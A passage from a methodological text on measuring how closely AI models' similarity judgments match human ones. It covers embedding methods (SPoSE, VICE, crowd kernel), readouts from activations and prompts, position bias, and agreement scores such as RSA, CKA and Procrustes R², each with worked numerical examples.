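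To fit the model, the program repeatedly draws a value from each entry's bell curve, replaces negative values with zero and computes the choice probabilities. It then adjusts the curves' means and standard deviations to fit both the choices and the prior.

Muttenthaler and colleagues use the standard deviations in a statistical test to decide which dimensions to remove. For each dimension, they count the objects whose value is above zero with at least 95% probability, after correcting for multiple tests, and remove the dimension if there are five or fewer. Before that correction, an object whose value has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 would count, because its value has a 99% probability of being above zero. If the mean were 0.2, the probability would fall to 84%, too low for the object to count. The fitting can stop when the number of dimensions has stayed the same for 500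 passes through the data.

On the full set of 1.45 million THINGS choices, VICE and SPoSE were about equally accurate (63.8% and 63.7%). But VICE needed fewer dimensions, 44 on average compared with 52, and a larger share of them recurred across runs, 87% compared with 81%. When Muttenthaler and colleagues used only 5% of the training choices, SPoSE did little better than guessing, while VICE still did much better. This matters for laboratory studies, which rarely collect more than a small fraction as many choices as THINGS.

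### Ordinal embedding

Anchored triplets need a different rule, because the participant compares two pairs instead of three. Ordinal embedding finds positions from such answers, using only which distance is smaller. One common choice rule, the crowd kernel, gives the probability that a person finds j more like the reference i than k is:

P(j rather than k) = (μ + d_ik²) / (2μ + d_ij² + d_ik²)

Here d is the straight-line distance between two points, and μ is a small constant. If the cat is the reference, the dog is 0.5 away, the spoon is 1.5 away and μ = 0.1, the probability of choosing the dog is (0.1 + 2.25) / (0.2 + 0.25 + 2.25), or 0.87. If the two distances were equal, it would be 0.5. The constant keeps the probability below 1 even when the dog and the cat share a position, so one careless answer can't rule out an otherwise good arrangement.

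The crowd-kernel loss is the average of −log P over the recorded answers, and the program moves the points to reduce it. An answer with a probability of 0.87 adds 0.14 to the total before averaging, while the opposite answer would add 2.04.

In *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 46 roughly round objects, including balls and fruit, which people compared either by size or by kind. The researchers placed the objects in two dimensions and set aside 20% of the answers to check the fit.

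Unlike SPoSE, ordinal embedding does not constrain the sign or sparsity of the coordinates. Rotating or shifting the whole arrangement leaves every distance unchanged, so the axes have no meaning of their own. Researchers therefore have to align two such spaces, for example by Procrustes analysis, before comparing them.

### Sample size for a given number of dimensions

A space with n items in d dimensions has n × d coordinates to estimate, and each two-option answer supplies at most one bit of information. According to the theory that Studdiford and colleagues cite, the number of anchored triplets required grows in proportion to n·d·log(n). The bound on prediction error falls with the square root of the number of judgments, so halving the bound takes four times as many judgments. The theory does not specify the constant that multiplies n·d·log(n), which can matter more than the rest of the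 formula.

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, built spaces for 128 of the THINGS concepts. They used 30 dimensions, enough to capture over 95% of the variance in the human space, and estimated that they needed at least 26,900 judgments. This matches n·d·log₂(n), which is 128 × 30 × 7 = 26,880, but their printed formula squares the logarithm, which would give 188,160. An appendix multiplies n·d·log(n) by 4 and assumes 29 dimensions to get 31,288, which is correct only for base-10 logarithms. Base 2 would give 103,936. They collected 35,000 judgments from each language model they tested.

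Other starting points give very different totals for the same 128 items and 30 dimensions:

| Basis | Judgments |
|---|---|
| n·d·log₂(n) | 26,880 |
| 2·n·d·ln(n), the rule behind the earlier example of ten images | about 37,300 |
| 5·n·d·log₂(n), the ratio in the study of round objects | 134,400 |
| Guarantee for VICE and SPoSE | about 309,000 |

The ratio of 5 comes from the 2,500 judgments that Studdiford and colleagues used for 46 objects in two dimensions. Muttenthaler and colleagues derived the guarantee in the last row, which applies to odd-one-out choices. If researchers round every entry to one of five levels, there is a 99.9% probability that the error rate on new triplets will be less than 10 percentage points above the rate on the triplets used for fitting.

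Such guarantees cover the worst case. By the same formula, all 1,854 THINGS concepts in 49 dimensions would require about 7.3 million choices, yet SPoSE came close to the noise ceiling with 1.45 million. So the 35,000 judgments may well be enough, but the formula alone can't establish that. A more direct test is to predict judgments left out of the fitting, and refitting the space with part of the data shows whether more judgments would still change it.

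### Naming the dimensions

SPoSE and VICE produce numbered dimensions without names. To name a dimension, a researcher sorts the objects by their values on it and looks for what the highest-scoring ones have in common. Martin Hebart, a member of the team, labeled all 66 dimensions of the larger THINGS space this way. The labels cover categories, materials, uses and appearance, but a dimension with an appealing label can still mix different properties. One of the original 49 dimensions combined plants with the color green, and the two separated when Hebart and colleagues fitted more data. Another new dimension distinguished desserts from other food.

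People who did not help build the space can check it. *How the mind sees the world* (Riesenhuber, 2020) describes two such tests of the 49 dimensions. In one, participants gave most dimensions highly consistent labels, such as "food-related" or "red". In the other, participants saw images with high and low values on a dimension, without its label, and rated other objects along it. Their ratings could predict how similar people would find pairs of these objects.

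*Revealing Key Dimensions Underlying the Recognition of Dynamic Human Actions* reports a version of the second test with videos. Twenty-one people rated 20 videos on 28 SPoSE dimensions, and similarities computed from their ratings correlated at 0.78 with those from the model. This is good evidence that people can recognize and use these dimensions when someone points them out, but weaker evidence that people rely on the dimensions when choosing an odd one out.

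Zheng and colleagues also predicted each dimension from property norms, which are tables of the properties that people list for concepts. They used 5,929 properties, such as "made of metal", across 496 concepts. The median correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.58. One dimension depended mostly on "is red", while others matched animals, metal or wood. These matches give the dimensions' labels some support from a task that involved no similarity judgments.

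The model did less well at predicting typicality. If a dimension measures how strongly an object belongs to a category, typical members should lie closer to the category's average. Zheng and colleagues found the expected correlation for weapons (0.69), vehicles (0.67) and three other categories, but the correlations for tools (0.34) and animals (−0.14) were not statistically significant. The space separates animals from other things well, but it does not show which animals people consider typical.

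The set of items also limits which dimensions can appear. *Core dimensions of human material perception* used over 1.8 million judgments of 600 photographs of materials and found 36 dimensions, including "green" and "repetitive". Because the photographs were all of materials, the experiment was very unlikely to produce a dimension for animals.

### Other spaces that fit the same choices

A space can predict choices almost perfectly without having the axes that people use. The vectors for the cat, the dog and the spoon have an alternative that fits equally well:

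| Object | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.99 | 0.12 |
| dog | 0.81 | 0 |
| spoon | 0.25 | 0.43 |

These are the earlier vectors after a rotation of about 30 degrees. Apart from rounding, the dot products are still 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, so every choice has the same probability as before. But "animal" no longer works as a name for the first dimension, because the spoon has a value of 0.25 on it. The entries now add up to 2.60 instead of 3.00, so SPoSE's penalty is lower for these vectors than for the earlier ones, whose dimensions were easier to name.

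Ruling out negative values and penalizing non-zero ones leaves fewer possible solutions and tends to produce dimensions that people can name. Both constraints are the analyst's choices, and there are reasons for them, since an object can hardly be less than "not at all" red and most properties don't apply to most things. But people's choices in the task don't show that either constraint holds in the mind. Zheng and colleagues also tried a version with straight-line distances instead of dot products, and it predicted choices only slightly less well.

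The number of dimensions is also uncertain. For a set of 36 foods, VICE predicted 69.3% of choices with 5 dimensions and SPoSE predicted 69.8% with 16, a difference in accuracy that was not statistically significant. For THINGS, the number of dimensions rises with the amount of data, and Hebart and colleagues estimated that it would level off at 67.5 (95% confidence interval 61.9 to 74.8). That estimate assumes that researchers keep using SPoSE with random triplets of the same objects.

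Gauthaman and Bonner (2025), in *Shared high-dimensional latent structure in the neural and mental representations of objects*, question whether the number of dimensions has a natural limit. They found that many of the 66 dimensions are correlated, so they replaced them with uncorrelated ones, ordered by how much of the variation among objects each explains. The amounts followed a power law, with each dimension explaining somewhat less than the one before and no sudden drop. They expect that a method without the sparsity and non-negativity constraints would reveal many more than 66 dimensions, although they have not yet tested this on the choices themselves.

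The arrangement of the concepts seems to depend much less on the method. Studdiford and colleagues took people's anchored judgments of 77 concepts and fitted them with both SPoSE and the crowd kernel. After the best-fitting rotation, scaling and shift, one space explained 99% of the variance in the other. Both methods used the same answers, so the result doesn't show that odd-one-out and anchored questions would produce the same space. But it suggests that researchers can compare people and models more safely by the distances between concepts than by individual dimensions.

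## Getting comparable judgments from a model

A participant in a similarity experiment can only answer questions. A researcher can ask a model the same questions in a prompt, but can also compute similarities directly from its activations. Both methods are readouts, or ways of obtaining the model's similarities, and both involve choices that can change the result.

### Activations of image models

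A neural network processes an image in a series of layers, each computing its activations from those of earlier layers. The researcher runs every image through the network, records the activations at one layer, and uses the cosine similarities between them to find the odd one out in each triplet.

Muttenthaler and colleagues found that early layers matched people's choices less well than late ones. In a network that classifies photographs, the obvious late layers to use are the final layer, which gives one score per category, and the layer before it. The final layer agreed better with people when the network was trained with the most common objective, but with other objectives the layer before it often did. For networks trained on ImageNet categories, they reported the better of the two results, which gives those networks a slight advantage over models for which they used only one layer.

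Once the activations are available, each further triplet takes very little computation. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* treats an image network, VGG-16, as a participant. The researchers recorded its activations for 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects, 13 per object, and used dot products instead of cosines to compute its odd one out for 20 million random triplets. They then fitted VICE to the network's choices and to people's, so both concept spaces came from the same procedure. But the network's choice for a given triplet is always the same, even when two pairs are almost equally similar, whereas people waver and disagree with each other.

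### Activations of language models

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each token at each layer. In most current models, that vector depends on the text before the token. So to get one vector for "dog", a researcher has to choose a surrounding text, a rule for combining token vectors and a layer.

In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 5,000 English nouns in four kinds of text. The first was the question "What is the meaning of the word dog?", with each noun in place of "dog". The next two were instructions for word tasks that included the noun. The fourth was a set of 50 web sentences containing the noun, and they averaged the vectors from these sentences. If a noun consisted of several tokens, they also averaged the tokens' vectors.

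The layer whose similarities best matched the model's own answers in a word task depended on the text. With the three short prompts, the match was closest about 30% of the way through the network, but with the averaged sentences it was closest at about 72%. A rule from image models, such as "use the second-to-last layer", therefore can't simply be applied to language models.

The vectors also crowd into a narrow cone. They share a large common component, so even unrelated words can have a high cosine. The usual remedy is mean-centering, which subtracts the average vector of all n words from each word's vector:

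x̃ᵢ = xᵢ − (1/n) Σ xⱼ

Suppose the average over a large vocabulary is (10, 10), and the vectors for dog, wolf and canoe are (12, 11), (11, 12) and (9, 8). Subtracting the average leaves (2, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, −2), and the cosines change as follows:

| Pair | Before centering | After centering |
|---|---|---|
| dog, wolf | 0.996 | 0.8 |
| dog, canoe | 0.9999 | −0.8 |
| wolf, canoe | 0.995 | −1 |

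Before centering, the dog and the canoe are the closest pair and the wolf is the odd one out. Afterwards, it is the canoe.

Schiekiera and colleagues tested the effect of centering by predicting each model's similarities from other sources, including other language models and the model's own answers. On average, the predictions explained 50.3% of the variance without centering and 58.7% with it. None of these sources was human judgments, so the gain doesn't show that centering brings a model's similarities closer to people's. The average that centering subtracts depends on the word list, so two studies with different lists can get different cosines for the same pair of words from the same model.

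### The linear probe

A model's vectors may contain the information that people use but weight it differently. Researchers can test this with a linear probe, which multiplies every vector by the same matrix. The matrix can stretch, shrink and mix the entries, and researchers choose it so that the new similarities predict people's choices.

Suppose the first entry of a network's vectors represents animals and the second represents vehicles. The dog has the vector (1, 0), the horse-drawn cart (1, 2) and the canoe (0, 2). The dot product is 4 for cart and canoe, 1 for dog and cart, and 0 for dog and canoe, so the dog is the odd one out. A matrix that triples the first entry and halves the second changes the vectors to (3, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 1). The dot product is then 9 for dog and cart and 1 for cart and canoe, so the canoe is the odd one out. Born and colleagues based the weights for that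 trial on the photograph of the deer, but an ordinary probe uses the same matrix W for every triplet.

To find W, Muttenthaler and colleagues minimize

−(1/n) Σ log P(observed choice) + λ‖W‖²

Here n is the number of triplets, and P comes from the same softmax rule as in SPoSE, with the dot product of Wxᵢ and Wxⱼ as the similarity of items i and j. The second term is a regularization penalty on the sum of the squared entries of W. If every entry were zero, all similarities would be zero and each answer would have a probability of one third. The penalty therefore pulls the predictions toward equal probabilities unless the choices provide enough evidence for unequal ones. The researchers tried five values of λ between 0.0001 and 1 for each network and kept the best one.

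Regularization alone can't make the test trustworthy. The VGG-16 layer described above has 4,096 units, so W would have about 16.8 million entries, while THINGS has only 1,854 objects. When a layer has more units than objects, some matrix can usually move every object's vector to any chosen position. A probe could then reproduce the human concept space even if the network's vectors were random numbers. It would also do well on new triplets of the same objects, because it would already have moved each object to the right place.

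Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore hold out whole objects. They assign two thirds of the objects to training and one third to testing, and discard every triplet that mixes the two groups. About 30% of triplets, or (2/3)³, fall entirely in the training group, and about 4%, or (1/3)³, fall entirely in the test group. This discards about two thirds of the data, leaving about 433,000 triplets for training and 54,000 for testing.

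A probe fitted to random vectors would fail this test, because nothing it learned about the training objects would apply to new ones. But if the training group includes wolves and the test group includes dogs, the probe only has to generalize to a new member of a familiar category. As a further check, Muttenthaler and colleagues applied W to photographs from two arrangement studies, where it also improved agreement with people.

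Raw cosines show which items a model treats as similar, while a good score after probing shows that its vectors contain enough information for a linear transformation to recover people's similarity judgments. The model itself may make little use of that information, and the transformation's weights are learned from human choices. In the cart example, the network gives the wrong answer before probing and the right one after, so a study that reports only the second result would hide a real difference between the network and people.

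### Asking the model

Studdiford and colleagues asked language models which of two items was more similar to a third and told them to respond only with the item's name. They sent each question separately, so earlier answers could not influence later ones. Schiekiera and colleagues gave each model a noun with a list of up to 16 others and asked for the two "most similar or closely related" words.

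The wording of a prompt can affect the model's answers. The prompt used by Schiekiera and colleagues gave "cat" and "leash" as example answers for "dog", but a leash is closely related to a dog without being much like one. A model that follows the example will count association as similarity. THINGS participants received no such criterion.

Researchers also have to fix the sampling settings. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the settings determine how the program picks one. If "wolf" has a probability of 0.6 and "canoe" 0.4, deterministic decoding always picks "wolf". Sampling at a temperature of 1 picks it 60% of the time, and lowering the temperature to 0.5, which exaggerates differences in probability, raises that to 69%. Repeating a question at a temperature of 1 shows how close the decision was, but repeating an identical prompt with deterministic decoding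 adds no information. Studdiford and colleagues used each model's default settings. These can differ, so a difference in scores between models may partly reflect the settings.

Some answers are unusable because the model refuses, adds an explanation or names a word that was not an option. In the study by Schiekiera and colleagues, the share of valid first answers ranged from 62.3% to 96.9% across models. After an invalid answer, the program sent a second prompt that restated the rules, and if that failed, it tried up to five more times with random sampling. This raised the share of valid answers to at least 96% for seven of the eight models, but only to 86.8% for the other. Discarding the remaining failures is harmless if they are random, but if a model fails mostly when no option resembles the given word, the remaining answers will make its preferences look clearer than they are.

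### Position bias

Language models may also favor an option because of its label or its place in the list. *GYROval* (2026) cites an experiment with a balanced set of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, in which an older model, LLaMA-30B, chose option A 34.6% of the time and option D only 15.8%. The letters caused more of this bias than the positions did. Asking for a word instead of a letter, as both similarity studies did, avoids the bias from letters but not the bias from position.

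Newer models still show position bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models show less of it, and that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt reduced it in almost all models tested. Worked examples made it worse in some, including DeepSeek-V3.2. According to *GYROval*, step-by-step reasoning does not eliminate the bias, and reordering the options is the only workable remedy for models available only through a company's interface. This evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, and position could matter more in similarity trials, where two options are often about equally good.

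Randomizing the order prevents the bias from favoring particular concepts, but the model's answers can still depend on position instead of the question. If a model always picked the first option, its answers would be random, and a concept space fitted to them would have no meaningful structure. Asking each question in both orders reveals this dependence on position. If a model chooses "wolf" over "canoe" 90% of the time when "wolf" comes first and 70% when it comes second, the 80% average is a fairer estimate of its preference, and the 20-point gap measures the effect of order.

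*CCD-Bench* (2025), a test of cultural values, shows how well balancing the order of answers can work with ten options. Across 17 models, position had a negligible effect by the study's measure, although a slight preference for the first option remained. For one group of answers, 15.6% of selections came from the first position, compared with the 10% expected from an even spread.

### Which readout is fairer?

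Studdiford and colleagues prefer prompts for two reasons. There is no general method for identifying which part of a language model holds its knowledge of concepts, so a layer that works for one family of models may not work for another. Prompts also let researchers give people and models the same test, which Studdiford and colleagues call a "species-fair" comparison.

They take that term from the psychologist Chaz Firestone, whose *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) separates what a system knows, its competence, from what it does when tested, its performance. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support. They seem to know that things fall and to lack only the motor control to hold on. Similarly, a chimpanzee's failure to speak could be due to its vocal tract, so researchers taught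 a chimpanzee sign language instead. It learned some signs but not the grammar, which is much better evidence of a missing ability than its failure to speak.

These examples don't support giving everyone an identical test. Firestone wants researchers to allow for each system's limitations by placing humanlike limits on machines, placing machinelike limits on people or adapting the task to each. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the distinction between competence and performance to language models. Asking some models a question in words may be as unsuitable as giving a chimpanzee a speaking test.

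Base models have learned to continue text but have had no training in following instructions, so they may respond to a question by writing another one. Studdiford and colleagues added "Answer:" to the end of the prompt for these models to encourage an answer. Even so, some base models agreed with people less than their scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a broad test of reasoning, would suggest. Across models, agreement with people correlated at 0.68 with scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following. Answers to prompts can't show whether training a model to follow instructions changes its concepts or only helps the model express them.

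Activations avoid the problem, because a researcher can compute a cosine without the model having to understand a question. The researcher also doesn't have to handle refusals or put a list of options in order. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank showing that the extra demands of a task can hide what a model can do, which supports using a readout with fewer demands.

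But activations also have limitations. Once the researcher has fixed the text around each word, the vector for "dog" is the same whatever the other two items are, so cosines between such vectors can't show the context effects that Tversky found in people. In a prompt, the model processes all the items together, so its answers can show both context effects and asymmetries. Prompts are also often the only option for commercial models whose developers don't release the activations. The two methods can give different results for the same model, so they aren't interchangeable.

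### Names instead of photographs

In the comparison by Studdiford and colleagues, people had seen three photographs and picked the odd one out, while the models read three names and picked the closer of two options. Without the photographs, some names could be ambiguous. The photograph for "mouse" showed the animal, but a model could read the word as the computer device. "Bow" meant a knot with two loops, but a model could take it for the weapon. Even the study's own list of concepts classes "honeypot" as a container but defines it as a South African shrub.

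Studdiford and colleagues found that concepts whose names have several meanings tended to be farther from their positions in the human space. Some of the apparent disagreement may therefore come from people and models judging different things. A definition in the prompt would settle the meaning. Showing the photographs to a model that accepts images would come closer to the human test.

### Human judgments in the training data

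The human answers may have been in a language model's training data, since the THINGS choices are public, and so is the concept space that Hebart and colleagues fitted to them. Memorizing the individual choices would help little with new random triplets, because the choices cover at most 0.4% of all possible triplets. Memorizing the fitted space would help far more, because it supplies an answer for every triplet. A model that had memorized the space could match people on this task without organizing its concepts that way in any other task.

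No one knows how much this has raised any model's score. Researchers could check by collecting new judgments, after the model's training cutoff, on concepts outside THINGS. If the model agreed with people much less on the new concepts, and people judged those concepts at least as consistently as the old ones, memorization would be a likely reason. Learning from ordinary writing that dogs resemble wolves is not a concern, because that is how a language model acquires its concepts.

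## Scoring the agreement between model and human judgments

Comparing a model's similarity judgments with people's produces thousands of agreements and disagreements, which researchers summarize in a score. Five scores are common, and each leaves out some information, so the same model can look close to people on one and far from them on another.

### Odd-one-out accuracy and the noise ceiling

The simplest score is the share of triplets on which the model and a person pick the same odd one out. Guessing gives 33.3%. The maximum is well below 100%, because people disagree and a model gives only one answer per triplet. If 15 of 25 people pick the canoe, 7 the dog and 3 the cart, the model can match at most 60% of them, by picking the canoe.

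The noise ceiling is this best possible score averaged over many triplets. For THINGS, researchers collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 randomly chosen triplets. Muttenthaler and colleagues report the resulting ceiling as 67.22%, give or take 1.04 percentage points.

An accuracy is easier to interpret as a position between chance and the ceiling:

(accuracy − chance) / (ceiling − chance)

A model with an accuracy of 61.5% is (61.5 − 33.3) / (67.22 − 33.3), or 83%, of the way from chance to the ceiling. VICE, with an accuracy of 64%, is about 90% of the way. Given the margin of error on the ceiling, the first figure could be anywhere from 81% to 86%.

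The ceiling is probably a little too high, because chance affects which of the 25 answers is most common and how many votes it gets. If everyone guessed, the most common answer would get about 43% of the votes on average, more than the 33.3% expected for any particular answer. The ceiling also applies only to predictors that give everyone the same answer, and a predictor that used each person's preferences could exceed it. Because the ceiling depends on the set of triplets, each kind of triplet in *Levels* needs its own.

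Accuracy does not measure how close a decision was. Cosines of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 produce the same odd one out as cosines of 0.41, 0.40 and 0.39.

### The likelihood of human choices

A second score uses the probability that a model gives to each choice people made. The softmax rule supplies these probabilities from the model's similarities. McFadden's R² then compares them with guessing:

R² = 1 − Σ log P(observed choice) / [N log(1/3)]

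Here N is the number of choices. The score is 0 for a model that gives every option a probability of one third, and 1 for a model that gives every observed choice a probability of 1. It can be negative, as in this example with three choices:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first choice | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Probability of the second choice | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Probability of the third choice | 0.2 | 0.01 |
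| Accuracy | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| McFadden's R² | 0.23 | −0.44 |

Both models miss only the third choice, but model B all but ruled it out, and that one error outweighs its two good predictions.

Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026) use this score for image models in *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*. Before applying the softmax rule, they divide the cosines by a temperature, which they fit separately for each participant. Fitting the temperature keeps a model from scoring lower merely because its cosines are close together, and allows for people who choose less consistently. But it also makes the score independent of the overall scale of the model's similarities.

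McFadden's R² also has a noise ceiling, which can be low. Suppose that on every triplet 70% of people choose one option, 20% another and 10% the third. A model that predicted exactly these percentages would have an R² of only 0.27, even though no model could predict the group's choices better. An R² of 0.2 might therefore be a good result, and it is not comparable to an accuracy or a correlation of 0.2.

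### Representational similarity analysis

Ratings and arrangements produce a table of similarities instead of choices. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates this table with the model's. Each pair appears twice in a table, and the diagonal only compares items with themselves, so researchers use just the entries above the diagonal. Four items give six pairs:

| Pair | Human rating | Model cosine | Human rank | Model rank |
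|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog, wolf | 9 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| cart, canoe | 6 | 0.7 | 2 | 2 |
| dog, cart | 4 | 0.2 | 3 | 5 |
| wolf, cart | 3 | 0.3 | 4 | 4 |
| dog, canoe | 2 | 0.4 | 5 | 3 |
| wolf, canoe | 1 | 0.1 | 6 | 6 |

The Spearman correlation uses only the ranks. With m pairs and no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ D² / [m(m² − 1)]

where D is the difference between a pair's two ranks. Two pairs differ by 2 ranks, so the sum is 8 and ρ = 1 − 48/210 = 0.77. The Pearson correlation, which uses the numbers themselves, is 0.88 for the same table. Kendall's τ_A takes every two pairs, checks whether people and the model put them in the same order, and subtracts the share of disagreements from the share of agreements. Here 12 of the 15 comparisons agree and 3 disagree, so τ_A is 0.6. An RSA score therefore means little unless the study names the coefficient.

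Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend rank correlations because there is usually no reason to expect a linear relation between the two sets of similarities. However, a rank correlation ignores how large the differences between similarities are. The score would be the same whether people found a dog and a wolf slightly or vastly more alike than a cart and a canoe.

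They also found that Spearman's coefficient can favor models that predict many ties, as a model made only of category labels does. In simulated data whose true structure they knew, two such simplified models scored significantly higher than the true model. With τ_A, the true model scored higher than both.

Nili and colleagues' method for estimating the noise ceiling in RSA requires a table from each participant. They correlate each person's table with the average of everyone's tables, which gives an upper estimate because the average includes that person. Leaving the person out of the average gives a lower estimate. A model that scores below this range leaves something about people's judgments unexplained. If a model reaches the range but the range is low, researchers need better data before they can find any remaining faults in the model.

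### Procrustes R² and centered kernel alignment

Procrustes R² compares two concept spaces directly. The program shifts, rotates and uniformly scales the model's space until its points lie as close as possible to the matching human points. Studdiford and colleagues, who use it as their main score, define it as

R² = 1 − (squared distances that remain) / (squared distances of the human points from their average)

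Suppose people's judgments place dog, wolf and canoe at 0, 1 and 5 on a line, and a model's place them at 0, 2 and 4. Shifting both averages to zero gives −2, −1 and 3 for people and −2, 0 and 2 for the model. Multiplying the model's shifted positions by 1.25 fits them best to the human ones, leaving errors of 0.5, 1 and 0.5, whose squares add up to 1.5. The squares of the shifted human positions add up to 14, so R² is 1 − 1.5/14, or 0.89.

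Rotation doesn't affect the score, so the score can't show whether a model has the same individual dimensions as people, such as one for animals. It can also be high for reasons unrelated to the model. With only two items, any two spaces match perfectly. A rotation in 30 dimensions has 435 adjustable angles, so even 128 random points in each of two unrelated spaces would give an R² of roughly 0.16.

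Centered kernel alignment (CKA) requires no fitting. The researcher subtracts the average vector from each system's vectors, makes a table of the dot products between all items, and computes the cosine between the two tables. If V and W contain the centered vectors, one row per item, the linear version is

CKA = ‖VᵀW‖² / (‖VᵀV‖ ‖WᵀW‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. For the three points on a line, it is 10² / (14 × 8), which is again 0.89. In more dimensions the two scores usually differ. CKA ignores shifts, rotations and overall scale, and the directions in which the items vary most dominate it. A fine distinction that people care about may hardly affect the result if it takes up little of the model's variance.

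CKA also has several versions. In their survey, Muttenthaler and colleagues list three ways to estimate the quantity in its formula, one of them known to be biased, and warn that the choice can change the score a lot.

The same survey gives an example of two scores that disagree completely. One system uses 99% of its units for signal A and 1% for signal B, while another does the reverse. A regression that predicts one system from the other measures what information they contain, so it would score them as identical because each contains both signals. RSA depends on which information dominates the similarities, so it would score them as very different because A determines most of the similarities in one and B in the other. In practice the scores often agree better. Across the language models that Studdiford and colleagues tested, RSA and CKA correlated highly with Procrustes R².

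### How categories inflate a score

A model can get a high score by separating animals from boats, even if it is wrong about everything else. Take three animals and three boats. People give the pairs within each category similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and every pair of an animal and a boat 0.1. The model reverses the order within each category:

| Pairs | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| dog, wolf; canoe, kayak | 0.9 | 0.7 |
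| dog, fox; canoe, ferry | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| wolf, fox; kayak, ferry | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| the nine mixed pairs | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The Pearson correlation over all 15 pairs is 0.96, because the gap between 0.1 and the other values accounts for most of the variation. Odd-one-out accuracy is inflated too. Of the 20 possible triplets, 18 mix the categories, and the model gets all of these right. Its accuracy is therefore 90%, even though it fails both of the triplets that test its knowledge of animals or boats.

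One remedy is to score the pairs within categories separately. Another is to calculate what category labels alone would score, by giving every pair within a category a similarity of 1 and every mixed pair 0:

| | Pearson | Spearman | τ_A | Pearson within categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with reversed order | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.40 | −1 |
| Category labels only | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.51 | undefined |
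| Exact copy of the human table | 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 1 |

The model does worse than the labels on every coefficient, so its 0.96 is no evidence that it captures anything beyond the two categories. (Even a perfect copy gets a τ_A of only 0.63, because pairs that people rate equally never count as agreements.)

The baseline also matters with real data. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models* (Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues, 2017) compared two early image networks with the judgments of 16 people who had arranged 92 pictures by similarity. Other people had labeled the pictures with categories such as "animal" and "face". The researchers fitted weights for the labels and for the networks' activations, then tested both on pictures they had not used for fitting. The labels predicted the arrangements better than any layer of either network, and adding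 a network layer to the labels did not improve the prediction. An earlier study of object similarity, *Visual features as stepping stones toward semantics*, also found that a category-based model explained people's judgments almost completely.

Fifteen of the 16 participants said they had arranged the pictures by category, which may partly explain the labels' success. Even so, the result shows that the networks could have achieved significant correlations with people using only the information in a list of labels.

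A single score can also hide a model's failure to capture broad categories. In *Adapting Deep Network Features to Capture Psychological Representations* (2016), an image network explained a fair share of the variance in people's similarity judgments of animal pictures. It placed zebras next to other zebras but missed the major divisions between groups of animals in the human judgments.

*Levels* has three kinds of triplet, which makes it easy to score a model on each kind separately. Demircan and colleagues used these triplets to test whether further training on many small learning tasks had brought four image models closer to people. The models clearly improved in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was one model's score on triplets from a single category, which a combined score could have hidden.

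### Permutation tests

A permutation test estimates how often a score at least as high as the observed one would arise if the model's similarity judgments were unrelated to the human ones. The researcher repeatedly shuffles the item labels in one table, moving each item's row and column together, and recalculates the score after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of labelings, including the original, that score at least as high as the original.

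The four items from the RSA example have 24 possible labelings. Four of them, including the true one, give a Spearman correlation of at least 0.77, so p = 4/24, or 0.17. With so few items, a correlation this high could easily be chance. Six items have only 720 labelings, and Nili and colleagues' software requires at least 20 items for this test.

A model that gets only the categories right can still pass a test that shuffles all the labels. With two categories of three, 72 of the 720 labelings keep each category together, and all of these score at least as high as the reversed model, so its p-value is 0.1. With two categories of ten, only about one labeling in 92,000 keeps the categories together, so a similar model would pass easily. Shuffling only within categories tests the finer structure. All of these labelings score at least as high as the reversed model, which gives it a p-value of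 1.

The test also can't show that one model matches human judgments better than another, because its null hypothesis is that a model's judgments are unrelated to people's, not that two models' judgments are equally related to them. To compare models, researchers need to know how much the difference between the models' scores would vary in a new experiment.

### Resampling items instead of pairs

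The 190 pairs among twenty items are not independent, because each item belongs to 19 of them. One misleading photograph of a dog can shift 19 similarities at once. Treating the pairs as independent makes a score look more certain than it is.

Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, resample whole items, a procedure called bootstrapping. From 20 items, the program draws 20 at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score from the corresponding rows and columns of both tables. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the scores shows how much the result depends on which items the researchers chose. If the program draws the dog twice, it leaves out the dog's similarity to itself, because that entry would match in both tables whatever the model had learned.

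To generalize to new people as well as new items, researchers have to resample both. The obvious method overestimates the uncertainty, because it counts the measurement noise three times. Schütt and colleagues correct for this by combining three estimates of the variance:

corrected variance = 2 × (people only + items only) − both together

Suppose differences among people contribute 2 to the variance, differences among items 3, and noise 1, for a true total of 6. Resampling only people gives 2 + 1 = 3, and resampling only items gives 3 + 1 = 4. Resampling both gives 2 + 3 + (3 × 1) = 8. The corrected estimate is 2 × (3 + 4) − 8 = 6.

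If a comparison includes fitted weights, as with a linear probe, Schütt and colleagues hold out people as well as items from the fitting.

### Matching ratings without matching structure

A model may give humanlike ratings on average and still arrange the individual items differently. Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, measured both kinds of agreement. Their 240 sentences included idioms, jokes, sarcasm and slang. Half were altered to remove these features, for example by changing "bite the bullet" to "eat the bullet". Each of 211 students rated about 32 sentences from 1 to 10 on 40 questions, such as whether a sentence was sarcastic. Four language models rated all 240 sentences.

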